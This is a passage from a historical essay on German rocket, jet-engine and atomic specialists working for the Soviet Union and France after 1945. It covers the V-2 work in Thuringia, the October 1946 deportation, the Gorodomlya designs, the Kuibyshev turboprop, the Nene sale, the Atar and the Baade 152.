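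The Soviet team also grew stronger. General Lev Gaydukov, who oversaw the work, gave Stalin a list of rocket engineers whom the police had arrested before the war, and asked for them. Korolev and Glushko arrived in September. In October Korolev travelled to Cuxhaven on the North Sea, where the western Allies were firing V-2s, but a general refused to let him in, so he watched from outside the fence.

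In early 1946 many officials in Moscow wanted to end the work and bring the Soviet specialists home by February. Gaydukov and the armaments minister, Dmitry Ustinov, had it expanded instead, according to Chertok's *The Institute Nordhausen*, a chapter of his memoirs. In March Gaydukov merged the scattered groups into Institute Nordhausen, with himself as director and Korolev as chief engineer. By the summer it employed about 6,000 Germans.

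Soviet and German staff worked together at several sites. At Sömmerda they put together a full set of drawings and restored what was missing. The Montania factory rebuilt engines and fuel pumps, and the engines then went to Lehesten for test firing. Institute Rabe, now a branch of the larger institute, supplied the guidance equipment, and a works at Kleinbodungen assembled the missiles. In Bleicherode, a group in an empty savings bank calculated trajectories, and another group learned the launch procedure. Gröttrup's own bureau wrote a history of the V-2's development, and Chertok also told him to start designing longer-range missiles.

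Guidance instruments were the hardest parts to replace. Nikolai Pilyugin, one of the Soviet heads of Institute Rabe, told Korolev that any Soviet aircraft factory could rivet the body of a rocket as well as the Germans, but that nobody in the Soviet Union could yet make the instruments. By August 1946 Kleinbodungen had parts for more than 20 missiles but far too few instruments. The institute ordered gyroscopes from the Zeiss works at Jena, which had never made this type but delivered 20 sets by September. Magnus and Hoch warned that these would be less precise than the Siemens originals, but the Soviet engineers were not very worried at the time. They searched the ruins of the underground factory for electronic parts and sent Germans into the western zones to barter food, tobacco and alcohol for them.

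By October the institute had completed 12 missiles and collected enough parts for about ten more. Each of the 12 had at least ten recorded faults during ground tests. Contacts failed to close or closed when they should have stayed open, and smoke came out of the missile. To find each fault, the engineers had to work out how the whole circuit was meant to behave, which taught them more about the missile than any set of drawings would have.

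Chertok argues, plausibly, that the Soviet Union could not have provided such working conditions at home in the first two years after the war. In Thuringia, the institute could order gyroscopes, test benches and even two special trains from German companies, which delivered within months. The trains had laboratories and sleeping cars for use at a future firing range. The institute also trained Soviet engineers. Almost every chief designer of the Soviet space programme up to the late 1980s worked in Germany in these two years, and Korolev said that their most valuable achievement there was forming a team.

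The Germans had good reasons to take part. A graduate engineer's rations for two weeks included 60 eggs, five pounds of butter and twelve pounds of meat, when many Germans were hungry. Mick points out that in 1946 the rocket researchers in the Soviet zone had better working conditions than those in the United States, and that Gröttrup had more say over his work than von Braun did. The Soviet government was putting large resources into missiles, while the American government had no programme for developing new ones.

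### The night of 22 October 1946

The arrangement in Thuringia could not last because the Allies had agreed that nobody should develop weapons in Germany. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* also describes Soviet officials' worries about thousands of Germans who knew about secret work and could move around fairly freely. Some officials opposed bringing the specialists to the Soviet Union because they did not want the competition, but Stalin decided in April 1946 to move them. The decree he signed on 13 May, which founded the Soviet missile industry, called for transferring 2,000 German specialists by the end of the year.

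Ivan Serov, a secret police general, planned the operation. In early October he asked the Soviet managers at Institute Nordhausen for a list of the Germans who would be useful in the Soviet Union, and told them he would take these people whether or not they wanted to go. The Germans could bring their families and furniture. The managers' only other task was to hold a farewell banquet, and Serov advised them to get the Germans "good and drunk" to soften the shock. The operation was set for just after elections in the Soviet zone.

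About 200 people attended the banquet at a restaurant in Bleicherode, supposedly held to celebrate the first dozen missiles. The Soviet hosts were under orders not to drink. The party ended at about one in the morning. At four, hundreds of army lorries drove into the town, and at each house an interpreter woke the family and read out an order. One engineer took pills and asked for Pilyugin, who promised him work in his own field. A doctor found that the pills were harmless. Gröttrup's wife, Irmgard, refused to leave without her two cows, so the officers added a goods wagon to the train and filled it with hay. The institute's archivist complained that nobody had come for her. Chertok thought she was perhaps the only real volunteer on the train, because her husband was a prisoner of war in the Soviet Union and she hoped to find him.

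Chertok remembered the Germans as obedient and the night as orderly, but Fritz Karl Preikschat, an engineer whom the Soviets deported in the same operation, remembered that the soldiers had a key to his flat. About half a dozen of them surrounded him with machine guns, and they checked the toilet for an escape route before letting him use it.

The same thing happened across the Soviet zone and in Berlin. Mick puts the number of experts at about 2,300, and the historian Matthias Uhl counts 2,552 with 4,008 relatives, 6,560 people in all. The Soviets had 92 trains ready for them. Magnus's later estimate of 20,000 is much too high. More than half of the specialists Uhl counted, 1,385, went to the aviation ministry to work mostly on aircraft and jet engines. The armaments ministry took 515 and the communications ministry 358. Chemistry, shipbuilding, film and other industries shared the rest.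 Only 302, about one in eight, were rocket specialists.

The western Allies protested in the Control Council, where the Soviet representative disputed that the Germans had gone against their will. The council dropped the subject within a week. The name Operation Osoaviakhim came from a Soviet society that trained civilians for defence. A news agency in the American zone used a garbled form of the name the day after the deportation, and the name has not turned up in Soviet archives.

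Force may have been unnecessary for some of the most important specialists. A minority had been willing to work in the Soviet Union for a limited time. A protest letter written a week after the deportation, quoted by Mick, called it "injurious to the honour" of those who had already decided not to resist a transfer. Most of the specialists had joined the institutes in the Soviet zone voluntarily and regarded their removal as a breach of contract.

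### Podlipki, Khimki and Gorodomlya

The Soviets split up the rocket specialists. Of the 198 from Gröttrup's organisation, 99 went to Podlipki, a town outside Moscow where Korolev was a chief designer at NII-88, the new central missile institute. Another 23 went to Glushko's engine bureau at Khimki, also near Moscow. The remaining 76 went to a branch of NII-88 on Gorodomlya, an island in Lake Seliger about 200 miles north-west of Moscow. A further 43 Germans joined a guidance institute where Pilyugin worked.

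Many of the Germans earned more than their Soviet supervisors. Gröttrup started on 7,000 roubles a month, with a six-room villa and a car with a driver. A German graduate engineer got about 4,000. Chertok, who was now deputy chief engineer of NII-88 and supervised the Germans working on guidance, got 3,000 and lived with his family in two rooms of a shared flat.

By the middle of 1948 NII-88 had moved most of its Germans to Gorodomlya Island, which had housed a foot-and-mouth disease laboratory until the war. According to Zak's *History of the Gorodomlya Island*, a barbed-wire fence enclosed the whole shore and armed guards watched the two piers. Wives could usually go shopping on the mainland every two weeks under escort. In spring, when the ice was too thin to cross and too thick for boats, nobody could leave for days or weeks. The Germans planted gardens, put on concerts and laid out a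 tennis court. Irmgard Gröttrup wrote in her diary that the place looked like "an outsize toy village transplanted from Germany". She also wrote that families of three were living in one room and that quite a few people had money worries. The average salary on the island was about 2,900 roubles.

Gorodomlya had a wind tunnel, an electronics laboratory and an engine test stand, and its staff could design almost anything. But they could get very little of it built, because the island had no suppliers and they had very little contact with the rest of the Soviet missile industry. At Bleicherode, Gröttrup's colleagues had been able to get gyroscopes made at Jena in half a year.

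### Kapustin Yar and the R-1

In the autumn of 1947 a team of Soviets and 13 Germans fired 11 V-2s from Kapustin Yar, a new range on the steppe north of the Caspian Sea. The first two missiles flew about 200 kilometres, but one landed 30 kilometres off course and the other 180. Magnus and Hoch, who had warned about the Zeiss gyroscopes a year earlier, did the most to find and correct the guidance fault. Chertok admits that the flight tests proved them right about the instruments. Each of the 13 Germans received a bonus of 15,000 roubles, as much as Chertok earned in five months.

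These missiles had come from Germany, either complete or in parts. The next task was to make the V-2 in Soviet factories from Soviet materials. Several of Korolev's engineers had found faults in the German design and wanted to build a better one, but Ustinov had forbidden this when he visited Bleicherode in August 1946. He told them to copy the missile exactly first to prove that they could do as well, and said that anyone who disagreed could look for other work.

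Korolev's team first flew the R-1, the Soviet copy of the V-2, in September 1948, with no Germans present. Von Braun's Redstone, a better missile, first flew five years later. His team had spent the late 1940s without a serious project, while the Soviet Union had ordered an entire industry to learn from the V-2.

Ustinov's order to make an exact copy was probably right. A weapon from 1944 had little military value by 1948, but copying it taught Soviet factories to produce parts, alloys and instruments to a standard they had not met before, with a working original to check against. Korolev could then improve on the design. He designed the R-2 for twice the range, and the R-5 followed, with an engine that gave 44 tons of thrust. The Germans at Khimki helped Glushko to master the V-2 engine and increase its thrust. After that he no longer needed them, and by September 1950 they had gone home.

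### The designs that stayed on paper

In June 1947 Gröttrup's group proposed a missile of its own, the G-1, with a longer range and better accuracy than the V-2. The V-2 came down in one piece, so its whole body had to be strong enough to survive re-entry. The G-1's warhead would separate in flight, so the rest of the missile could be much lighter. Ustinov liked the proposal, but Korolev opposed it. Korolev was working on the R-1 and R-2 at the time, and NII-88 was lending some of its Soviet engineers to the Germans to help with their calculations.

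The institute's scientific council reviewed the G-1 for the last time on 28 December 1948. One of Korolev's deputies thought it less original than the Germans claimed. Yuri Pobedonostsev, a leading engineer at NII-88, said they deserved "praise and honor", not least because they had made some of its parts with hardly any workshops. Gröttrup replied that more work would be pointless unless they could build and test the missile. He did not get permission, and learned that the R-2, which also had a separating warhead, was going ahead instead.

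Ustinov came to Gorodomlya in April 1949 with a much harder task, a missile that could carry three tons for 3,000 kilometres. The Germans did not know that Korolev's team was working to the same requirement. Zak reports that the Germans considered as many as ten layouts for what became the G-4, and settled on a single-stage rocket shaped like a slim cone. This shape would keep the missile stable without fins, and the engine would swivel by up to four degrees to steer. The missile would weigh a little over 70 tons with its propellant and only 7 tons without it, including the warhead.

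The American historian Walter McDougall called the G-4 the most advanced rocket design of its day. But it needed an engine with 100 tons of thrust, nearly four times that of the V-2, and even the later R-5's engine produced less than half that much. The G-4 was never built, so its design figures were never tested. The Germans also designed the G-5, a winged glider with a rocket booster and a jet engine, which was never built either.

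NII-88 was still interested, and in July 1949 a commission took away all the preliminary drawings. Ustinov returned in October, apparently with Korolev, who normally avoided the Germans. In 1950 the Germans received more questions about details, but no invitation to help build the rocket. By then NII-88 was sending young Soviet engineers to the island to work alongside the Germans and learn from them, and Gröttrup called himself a "walking dictionary".

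### Working under compulsion

At first many of the deported Germans worked hard. Mick, who used the records of Soviet ministries and trade unions, found that the leading members of the rocket group were highly motivated in their first months in the Soviet Union, although they were angry about being deported. They wanted to finish what they had begun, and many believed that the sooner they fulfilled the plan, the sooner they could go home. When they finished, the ministries paid them extra and set new targets.

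As early as 1947, some of the specialists on Gorodomlya concluded that being creative would only prolong their stay, and they began to hold back. The authorities tightened discipline, which brought routine work back to an acceptable level but did not restore the flow of ideas. After 1949 many leading scientists in the various German groups refused new responsibilities for the same reason. They did what their managers required, wrote letters of protest and tried to become more trouble than they were worth.

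In December 1950 one of Ustinov's deputies asked the German group on Gorodomlya to develop a short-range rocket that burned nitric acid, which an army could store for much longer than liquid oxygen. (In Mick's account the project was an anti-aircraft missile.) Gröttrup refused to lead the work, citing the danger of the fumes. Hoch agreed to take over, but his colleagues made life so unpleasant for him that within days the authorities moved him and five others to Moscow, where they joined a team developing anti-aircraft missiles. Mick found that the specialists who went on to work on the anti-aircraft missiles got home several years after the last of those who had refused.

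Gröttrup's punishment was mild. He soon went back to work in the ballistics department, though in September 1951 the authorities moved his family from its house to a flat and cut his salary. The Soviet authorities generally treated the Germans much more gently than their own citizens. They arrested only a few dozen, although informers reported many anti-Soviet conversations. When the Germans' contracts at the institute NII-380 ran out in 1949, the director ignored their requests to go home. Thirteen of them stayed away from work for a week, and the ministry settled the matter by extending the contracts for a year. But in 1950 courts sentenced two specialists to 25 years in prison as the ringleaders of a half-day strike.

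The ministries had a practical reason to limit their use of threats. Mick points out that an employer cannot tell whether a scientist who produces no ideas is unwilling or has none to offer. Threats could therefore make the Germans come to work and produce drawings and calculations, but were much less effective at making them invent. The Soviet leadership understood this and relied mainly on high salaries and privileges, though it would not offer what the Germans wanted most, a date for going home.

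The German specialists' politics mattered less than one might expect. In April 1948 some of the Germans at one armaments factory celebrated Hitler's birthday. A Soviet report quoted one specialist there as saying he could not live among enemies, but it also noted that he worked well.

Isolation did at least as much damage as resentment. To protect secrecy, the Soviet authorities kept the Germans away from Soviet research, so the Germans' knowledge gradually went out of date. The ministries wanted to be rid of them because they became less useful every year but were still expensive to pay and guard. The best ones had learned too much about recent Soviet work to be sent home at once, so the ministries kept them for one to five years after their projects ended.

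It is therefore hard to say how much of the low output came from compulsion. Gröttrup's group was still willing to work in 1948, when NII-88 turned down the G-1, and in 1949, when the institute took the G-4 drawings and offered none of the group a job. Free and enthusiastic engineers would also have built very little on that island. But the deportation made the isolation more likely, because a government that has taken people by force can hardly trust them with its newest secrets and then let them go.

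The first 20 people to leave Gorodomlya, in 1951, were the least qualified technicians. Most of the others left in June 1952, but Gröttrup, Magnus and 18 more had to stay. They had little real work left, and one of their last tasks was to design an amphibious vehicle. They left in November 1953, eight months after Stalin's death. Gröttrup and Magnus ended up in West Germany.

### How much the Germans contributed

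Chertok thought that the Germans had little lasting influence. He wrote that the R-7, the intercontinental missile that launched Sputnik in 1957, was free of the "birthmarks" of German rocketry. Willy Ley, a German-born writer on rockets, went further and said that the Germans had built nothing for the Russians and introduced no innovations. Olaf Przybilski, a German writer on rocket engines, has instead pointed to similarities between later Soviet rockets and the studies from Gorodomlya. The historian Asif Siddiqi regards German help as essential in 1945 and 1946, when it greatly shortened the time needed to master the V-2, but marginal after 1947.

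Ley's version is too strong, since Magnus and Hoch helped correct the guidance at Kapustin Yar and other Germans worked on Glushko's engines. Chertok knew far more, but he had supervised the Germans and belonged to the team that took the credit. His memoirs also date the deportation a day late, and *German influence in USSR* (Chertok, 2004) puts it in November 1947, more than a year late. Soviet engineers also had political reasons to play down foreign help, because in January 1949 the Academy of Sciences called for a struggle against "kowtowing to the West". Still, Chertok is generous about the work in Thuringia and open about his own mistakes there, which makes him more believable when he says that the Germans mattered less later.

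The Germans had their own reasons to stress what they had done. One source for their side is a report that Gröttrup gave to the CIA in 1954. *Gorodomlya Island*, the memoir of the aerodynamicist Albring, reprints excerpts from it. Uhl describes the G-4 as a fundamental break with the V-2 in shape, steering and use of weight. The design is good evidence of what the group could do, but it does not show that Korolev used any of it.

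Korolev could have borrowed from the G-4, since his institute had the drawings from July 1949 onward. The R-7's side boosters taper rather like the G-4. But the R-7 was a cluster of five rockets that steered with small auxiliary engines, while the G-4 was a single rocket with a swivelling main engine. Two teams with the same requirement may also arrive at similar shapes independently. To prove borrowing, Przybilski would need something like a Soviet design paper that cites the German work, and Siddiqi finds no convincing evidence that Korolev borrowed from the G-4.

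The case for German influence is stronger for two smaller items, the engine and the R-2's separating warhead. Przybilski traces several of Glushko's engine improvements to German proposals, and Zak says the Germans had proposed the separating warhead earlier for the G-1. Korolev began studying a missile with a range of 600 kilometres while he was still in Germany in 1946, a year before Gröttrup proposed the G-1, so the R-2 as a whole was not a German idea.

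A CIA assessment quoted by Siddiqi reached much the same conclusion as he does. It called the German contribution very valuable and said it had saved the Soviet Union a lot of time, but saw no reason to think that Soviet engineers could not eventually have done the job alone. It also credited the V-2 with persuading Stalin to support missiles on a large scale. Shakhurin's decision in 1944 supports this last point. His engineers wanted to build a long-range missile and had already worked out much of the V-2 from its wreckage, but he sent them back to aircraft. The same people got an entire industry in May 1946, while they were still rebuilding the V-2 in Thuringia and after Ustinov had sent his deputy to see the work.

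## German jet engineers in the Soviet Union and France

Many of the Germans deported in October 1946 worked on jet engines. These engines are a better test than rockets of whether people or machines mattered more, because the victors got people and machines in several different combinations. The Soviet Union first had German engines and parts with little help from their designers. It then brought in two German engine teams with their machine tools, and bought British engines without the drawings or the people who had made them. France recruited a German design team that had already given its data to the Americans.

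### How the engines work

A turbojet draws in air at the front, and a compressor squeezes it. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas passes through a turbine, a wheel with blades around its rim, then leaves at the back and pushes the aircraft forward. The turbine drives the compressor through a shaft. In a turboprop, the turbine takes most of the energy out of the gas and also turns a propeller through a gearbox. Turboprops use less fuel than turbojets at moderate speeds, so they suit long-range aircraft.

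The turbine blades were the hardest parts to make. They glow red while the turbine spins thousands of times a minute, and the metal slowly stretches until it cracks. Durable blades need alloys rich in nickel and other metals that wartime Germany lacked. The Jumo 004, the Junkers engine in the Me 262 fighter, usually lasted only 10 to 25 hours.

Compressors were also difficult, especially the axial type that the Germans used. In an axial compressor, air passes through many alternating rows of small spinning and fixed blades. Each pair of rows adds a little pressure, and blades at slightly the wrong angle can disrupt the flow through the whole engine. The Rolls-Royce Nene had a centrifugal compressor, a single wheel that flings the air outwards. This type is sturdier and easier to make, but it makes the engine wide. The Spectator (1953) reported that British manufacturers were already giving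 up the centrifugal type.

### The copied Jumo 004 and BMW 003

*Military Trophies of the Soviet Union*, by the aviation historians Sobolev and Khazanov, lists 20 Jumo 004s and 15 BMW 003s among the engines that Soviet teams found and shipped home. A Junkers factory at Dessau was more valuable than these engines because it had built 2,700 Jumo 004s, still held huge stocks of parts, and had the equipment and methods for making and testing the engine. Soviet institutes were running captured engines on test benches by August 1945. By the end of the year, Soviet factories had built 110 Jumos and 30 BMWs, though many probably contained German parts.

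The Jumo copy became the RD-10 and the BMW copy the RD-20. The first Soviet jet fighters, the Yak-15 with one RD-10 and the MiG-9 with two RD-20s, flew on 24 April 1946, six months before the deportation. According to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-10A*, about 1,300 RD-10s were built at Ufa in the Urals between 1946 and 1948. The Jumo was a good engine to copy because Junkers had designed it for quick production. According to Warbirds Resource Group's *Junkers Jumo 004 Turbojet*, its designer chose six separate combustion chambers, although a single ring-shaped one would have been more efficient, and the Jumo entered service well before the more advanced BMW engine.

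At least one German-trained specialist helped the Soviet Union copy German jet engines. Ferdinand Brandner, an Austrian, had been technical director of the Junkers engine factory at Dessau. In May 1945 he gave the Soviet authorities all his technical papers, hoping they would let him join his family in Vienna. Instead, they put him in a prison camp near Moscow. In spring 1946 they sent him to Ufa, where the engine designer Vladimir Klimov was starting production of the RD-10.

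Like the originals, the copies wore out quickly. The BMW engine wore out even sooner when engineers replaced Tinidur, the German turbine alloy, with a Soviet one. A more powerful version could run for 100 hours at normal thrust but for no more than 25 at its full 1,050 kilograms, because the turbine blades failed. A factory in Kazan later raised the full-thrust limit to 50 hours, but by then, in 1947, the engine was too weak to be of much interest.

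### The turboprop team at Kuibyshev

The German engine teams reached Upravlencheskiy, a settlement on the Volga near Kuibyshev (now Samara), on 3 November 1946. The figures in Sobolev and Khazanov's *German Specialists in the USSR* add up to 662 specialists at the plant there: 350 under Alfred Scheibe, mostly from Junkers, 251 under Karl Prestel, mostly from BMW, and 61 instrument engineers. About half were workers rather than engineers or designers. The ministry moved 1,200 Soviet residents out of the settlement to make room. Unlike the rocket engineers on Gorodomlya, the engine teams had a factory, and more than 1,000 railway wagons of machine tools and laboratory equipment came from Dessau, Halle and other German cities.

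In December 1946 a deputy aviation minister asked the plant for a turboprop engine, saying that, according to Soviet research, turboprops could roughly double a bomber's range. This account comes from Sobolev and Khazanov's *Creation of the TV-2 (NK-12) Turboprop Engine*, which draws on ministry reports and Brandner's memoirs.

The Junkers team started from the Jumo 012, a large turbojet that had reached only the prototype stage in Dessau. Brandner, who joined in January 1947, suggested a combustion chamber that combined the BMW and Junkers designs. The engineers also cut the compression ratio from 6 to 4.5 to reduce strain on the engine. They could not find the causes of some vibrations because the plant had no precision instruments. In June 1948 a bearing broke in the 28th hour of an endurance run, and in July cracks appeared in the turbine and compressor blades. Later that year a turbine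 blade broke in the 94th hour of the engine's official 100-hour test.

By then Klimov was producing a copy of the British Nene. According to Sobolev and Khazanov, the ministry stopped work on the German 012 because the Nene gave almost the same thrust and weighed a third less. The CIA's *German Engineers in the USSR* (1951) credits the 012 with up to 3,300 kilograms of thrust, compared with 2,270 for the Nene. The German engine may therefore have compared better with the Nene than Sobolev and Khazanov suggest, but it still could not finish its test.

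The engineers also used the 012 as the starting point for the turboprop, adding a third turbine stage, a gearbox, a propeller and a small gas turbine to start the engine. In 1948 the ministry merged the Junkers and BMW bureaus to concentrate on the turboprop. The plant's director complained that the Germans had not overcome "elements of bourgeois competition" and were not sharing their experience. Scheibe became chief designer, with Prestel in charge of testing. Brandner headed only the design group, though popular histories often describe the engine as his.

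The Germans at Kuibyshev also had a stronger reason to finish their work than the rocket engineers did, because the authorities promised that they could go home once the turboprop passed its tests. Brandner imposed a strict working regime to get the engine through them, and Mick found that many colleagues hated Brandner for it. After the group returned to Germany, their protests kept him out of a senior job at the engine company Humboldt-Deutz.

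The engine, later called the TV-2, passed its 100-hour test in 1950 at just over 5,000 horsepower. The authorities paid bonuses to all the Germans but kept only part of their promise. They let 241 engine specialists leave that year and gave the several hundred who remained a harder task, a 12,000-horsepower engine for the Tu-95, an intercontinental bomber that Andrei Tupolev was designing.

The quickest solution was to join two TV-2s to one gearbox. The first Tu-95 flew with four of these pairs in November 1952. In January and April 1953 the gearbox failed official bench tests, but the flights continued. On 11 May a gearbox broke in the air. The bomber caught fire and crashed, killing the pilot and three of the crew.

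The plant had been working since 1951 on a single engine to replace the pairs, the TV-12. Sobolev and Khazanov give these figures for the whole line:

| Engine | Design begun | Power (horsepower) | Weight (kg) | Compression ratio | Turbine stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumo 022 (wartime project) | 1944 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 5.5 | 3 |
| TV-2 | 1947 | 5,000 | 1,700 | 5 | 3 |
| Paired TV-2 | 1951 | 12,500 | 3,780 | 6 | 3 |
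| TV-12 (NK-12) | 1951 | 12,000 | 2,900 | 9.5 | 5 |

The wartime design would have produced two horsepower per kilogram, the TV-2 produced almost three, and the TV-12 produced more than four. The gas entering the TV-12's turbine was also about 200 degrees hotter than in the TV-2, so the turbine needed much better blades.

German engineers contributed most to the TV-2. Its layout came from Junkers, and Germans ran design and testing. They worked with young Soviet engineers, including the entire 1947 graduating class of the engine department at Kuibyshev's aviation institute. Brandner thought these young engineers had an excellent grounding in theory but no practical experience. The Soviet side supplied the specification, the turbine alloys, the test benches and, from 1949, a capable director, Nikolai Kuznetsov, who had helped Klimov and Brandner put the RD-10 into production at Ufa.

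German and Soviet contributions are harder to separate in the TV-12 engine. A German engineer named Bockermann designed the gearbox with Soviet colleagues, and another, Enderlein, worked on the propeller. The turbine used Nimonic, a type of nickel alloy that British metallurgists had developed for jet engines. The first TV-12 was complete in early 1953, and the last Germans left the plant at the end of that year. Kuznetsov's Soviet team did the final testing and improvements, and the engine became the NK-12, named after Kuznetsov's initials.

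The NK-12 is still the most powerful turboprop ever to enter service, and Russia still flies the Tu-95 bomber it powers. Kuznetsov's bureau later designed the NK-8 turbofan without German help, and that engine powered two of the main Soviet airliners, the Il-62 and the Tu-154. The German team seems to have been very valuable, partly because the Soviet government put it in a working factory alongside young Soviet engineers who stayed on after the Germans left.

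### The British engine that came without its makers

In spring 1946 the Soviet government asked to buy two Rolls-Royce jet engines, the Nene and the smaller Derwent, and the right to manufacture them. Britain was in debt and needed Soviet timber. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* reports that the Air Ministry was not worried, because Rolls-Royce expected to stay several steps ahead of any customer. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, exclaimed "How mad we are!" at one meeting and warned that the Soviets might be making copies in three to five years.

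The British government refused to sell the manufacturing rights but allowed the sale of the engines. Hansard (1951), the official record of Parliament, gives the total as 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents. They left Britain between December 1946 and January 1948, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1948). For several months in 1947, two Soviet inspectors had permission to check the final assembly, testing and packing.

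Bevin's estimate was too long. A government account in Hansard (1953) dates a MiG-15 prototype with a Nene to July 1948. By October 1949, less than three years after the first delivery, the fighter was in service and Soviet factories were mass-producing the RD-45, a nearly exact copy of the engine.

Soviet engineers also improved the Nene. Their later version, the VK-1, had larger combustion chambers, turbine blades and tailpipe to let more air through. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Russian VK-1 Jet* lists its thrust as 6,000 pounds, against 5,000 for the original Nene. British experts who examined parts of MiG-15s captured in Korea found copies of the Nene, some with increased thrust. In 1951 Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the US Air Force, told a secret Senate hearing that the Soviet engine was better than any jet engine the United States had.

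In the 1953 debate the Labour MP George Wigg defended the sale, arguing that the engine was of little use without know-how. Engineers had told him that know-how was the real secret, and that the Russians "could not get that even if they got the engine". Toby Low, a junior minister in the Conservative government, replied that the Russians had taken the information they needed from the Nenes and copied them.

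Low was right about the copy, but that does not show that know-how was unimportant. Soviet engineers had learned much of what they needed from German engines. Klimov, who led the copying of the Nene, had spent 1946 putting the Jumo into production at Ufa with Brandner's help. The Nene's centrifugal compressor was also much easier to reproduce than an axial one. Alloys were harder to reproduce, because analysing a turbine blade does not always show an engineer how to make one. *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, a page on aviation history, identifies the lack of the original Nimonic alloy as the problem with the Soviet copy of the Derwent. Soviet factories still built about 859 of the copies.

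The sale of the Nene could plausibly have saved the Soviet Union two years. Low estimated that Britain's lead fell from five years in 1946 to no more than three by 1949, though he was attacking the previous government and had reason to put the loss high. The best German engine at Kuibyshev was still breaking turbine blades in late 1948, so without the Nene the MiG-15 would probably have been delayed or had a weaker engine.

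The Nene did not give the Soviet Union a lasting lead. Wigg suggested that it might have diverted the Russians from developing the German axial engines, but Low found no sign of this. In May 1954 a flypast over Red Square revealed Soviet bombers with axial engines that seemed far more powerful than Rolls-Royce's axial engine, the Avon. The Soviet engines came from the bureau of the designer Alexander Mikulin.

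### Oestrich's group in France

Hermann Oestrich led the development of the BMW 003 engine. According to AARG's *SNECMA Atar*, his team surrendered to American forces in April 1945 and handed over the engine's technical data. Oestrich turned down a job in the United States and accepted an offer from the French air ministry, and his team also went to work for France.

At first France let the group work in Germany, as it did with many other experts. By September Oestrich was in a former Dornier aircraft factory at Rickenbach, in the French zone near Lake Constance. Engineers from BMW and other German firms joined, and All-Aero's *SNECMA Turbomeca Atar / M26 / Super Atar* (2025) puts the group at about 200 people. They called it the Atelier Technique Aéronautique Rickenbach, whose initials gave the Atar engine its name. In October they finished a preliminary design that followed BMW's layout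 but was considerably larger and more powerful.

The French ministry agreed to a production contract on condition that the engine be made in France. In January 1946 it offered Oestrich's whole group a further five-year contract. His engineers had thus agreed to terms with an end date, unlike the Germans at Kuibyshev, who worked for a promise that the authorities could reinterpret. The group moved to Decize, a small town in central France, and worked with SNECMA, the new state-owned engine company. Oestrich later became a French citizen and SNECMA's technical director.

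The Atar first ran on 26 March 1948, around the time the Soviet Union began producing the RD-45. The Atar took longer than the RD-45 to enter service, and French squadrons did not fly it until the mid-1950s. In the meantime, France used the Nene, which the engine maker Hispano-Suiza built under licence. This gave France a working engine for its first jet fighters much sooner than Oestrich's team could.

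The Atar stayed in use much longer. Through a long series of improvements to the same basic engine, SNECMA's engineers raised its thrust from about 1,700 kilograms in the first version to about 7,200 in the one for the Mirage F1 fighter, which first flew in 1966. The later figure is with an afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust. Atars powered most French combat aircraft from the late 1950s to the 1970s, including the widely exported Mirage III. The French navy kept its last Atar-powered jets, the Super Étendards, until 2016.

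The Atar is probably the clearest success of any German team that moved abroad after the war. France had factories and an experienced aircraft industry that wanted a French engine, but had lost five years of development during the occupation. The Germans could supply much of what it had missed. They also trained French colleagues at SNECMA, which continued to design fighter engines after the Atar.

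### The Baade 152

Brunolf Baade, who had run experimental production at Junkers, volunteered to work for the Soviets in 1945 because he wanted to stay in aviation. After the deportation he led 332 German specialists at Podberezye, north of Moscow. They designed several jet bombers, the last of which was the swept-wing 150, but none went into production.

When Baade and many of his colleagues came home in 1954, the East German government built an aircraft industry around them in Dresden. Their main project was the 152, a four-engined jet airliner that drew on the 150 bomber. At nearby Pirna, engine specialists who had worked at Kuibyshev used their experience with the Jumo 012 to develop a turbojet for the airliner, the Pirna 014.

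The Pirna engine was not ready in time, so the first 152 flew with Soviet engines on 4 December 1958. It crashed on its second flight, in March 1959, killing all four people on board. Another prototype flew twice in 1960 with the Pirna engines. The government cancelled the project in 1961 and closed the aircraft industry, and workers scrapped the airliners still on the production line.

Baade's team had more experience of large jet aircraft than almost any other group in Germany, but many of the companies across Germany that had supplied Junkers with materials, instruments and parts no longer existed or were now in the west. East Germany had to develop these products itself or import them, which often required western currency that it did not have.

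Finding buyers for the 152 was an even bigger problem. East Germany's own airline needed only a few jets, so the project depended on Soviet orders. The Soviet Union had its own airliners and did not buy the 152, and western airlines could choose the Boeing 707 or the French Caravelle.

Brandner had similar trouble in the 1960s in Egypt, where he led development of an engine for a new fighter, the HA-300. Egypt had very little aircraft industry of its own and cancelled the fighter in 1969.

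## Uranium and German scientists in the Soviet atomic project

The Soviet Union took scientists, laboratories and uranium from Germany for its atomic project, and the uranium was probably the most useful. In May 1945 the project had almost none. Captured German stocks fuelled its first reactors, and a small German group showed how to turn the uranium into pure metal. Other Germans worked mainly on enriching uranium. Their work did little for the first Soviet bomb but eventually changed how most of the world enriches uranium.

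### Plutonium and enriched uranium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ in mass. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, whose atoms split easily when neutrons hit them, releasing more neutrons. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A bomb needs either plutonium, an element that hardly exists in nature, or uranium that is mostly uranium-235.

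A reactor can make plutonium from natural uranium. Engineers put tens of tons of the metal among blocks of graphite, which slows neutrons and makes them more likely to split uranium-235. Some of the neutrons released by each split keep the chain reaction going, while uranium-238 absorbs others and turns into plutonium. The reaction dies out if there is too little uranium or if impurities such as boron absorb too many neutrons, so the metal has to be extremely pure.

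The other route is enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes react almost identically, so enrichment relies on their small difference in mass. Both methods that matter here use uranium hexafluoride gas. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push the gas through a barrier with tiny pores. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, but the gain at each barrier is less than half a percent, so a plant needs thousands of stages. A centrifuge spins the gas in a tube, and the heavier molecules concentrate near the wall. Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, calculates that in a good early centrifuge the ratio of the isotopes differed by about 6 percent between the middle and the wall.

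### The search for German uranium

Soviet geologists had found almost no rich uranium ore before the war. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that the country had 1.5 tons of uranium at the end of 1940, and that the secret police, who had taken over the mines, counted 430 tons of ore in spring 1945. Most of that ore was rock, as ore from the country's first uranium mine contained 0.14 to 4.5 percent uranium oxide. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), the main account of German help to the project, reports that its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had seven tons of uranium oxide in May 1945. His first reactor would need 46 tons of uranium.

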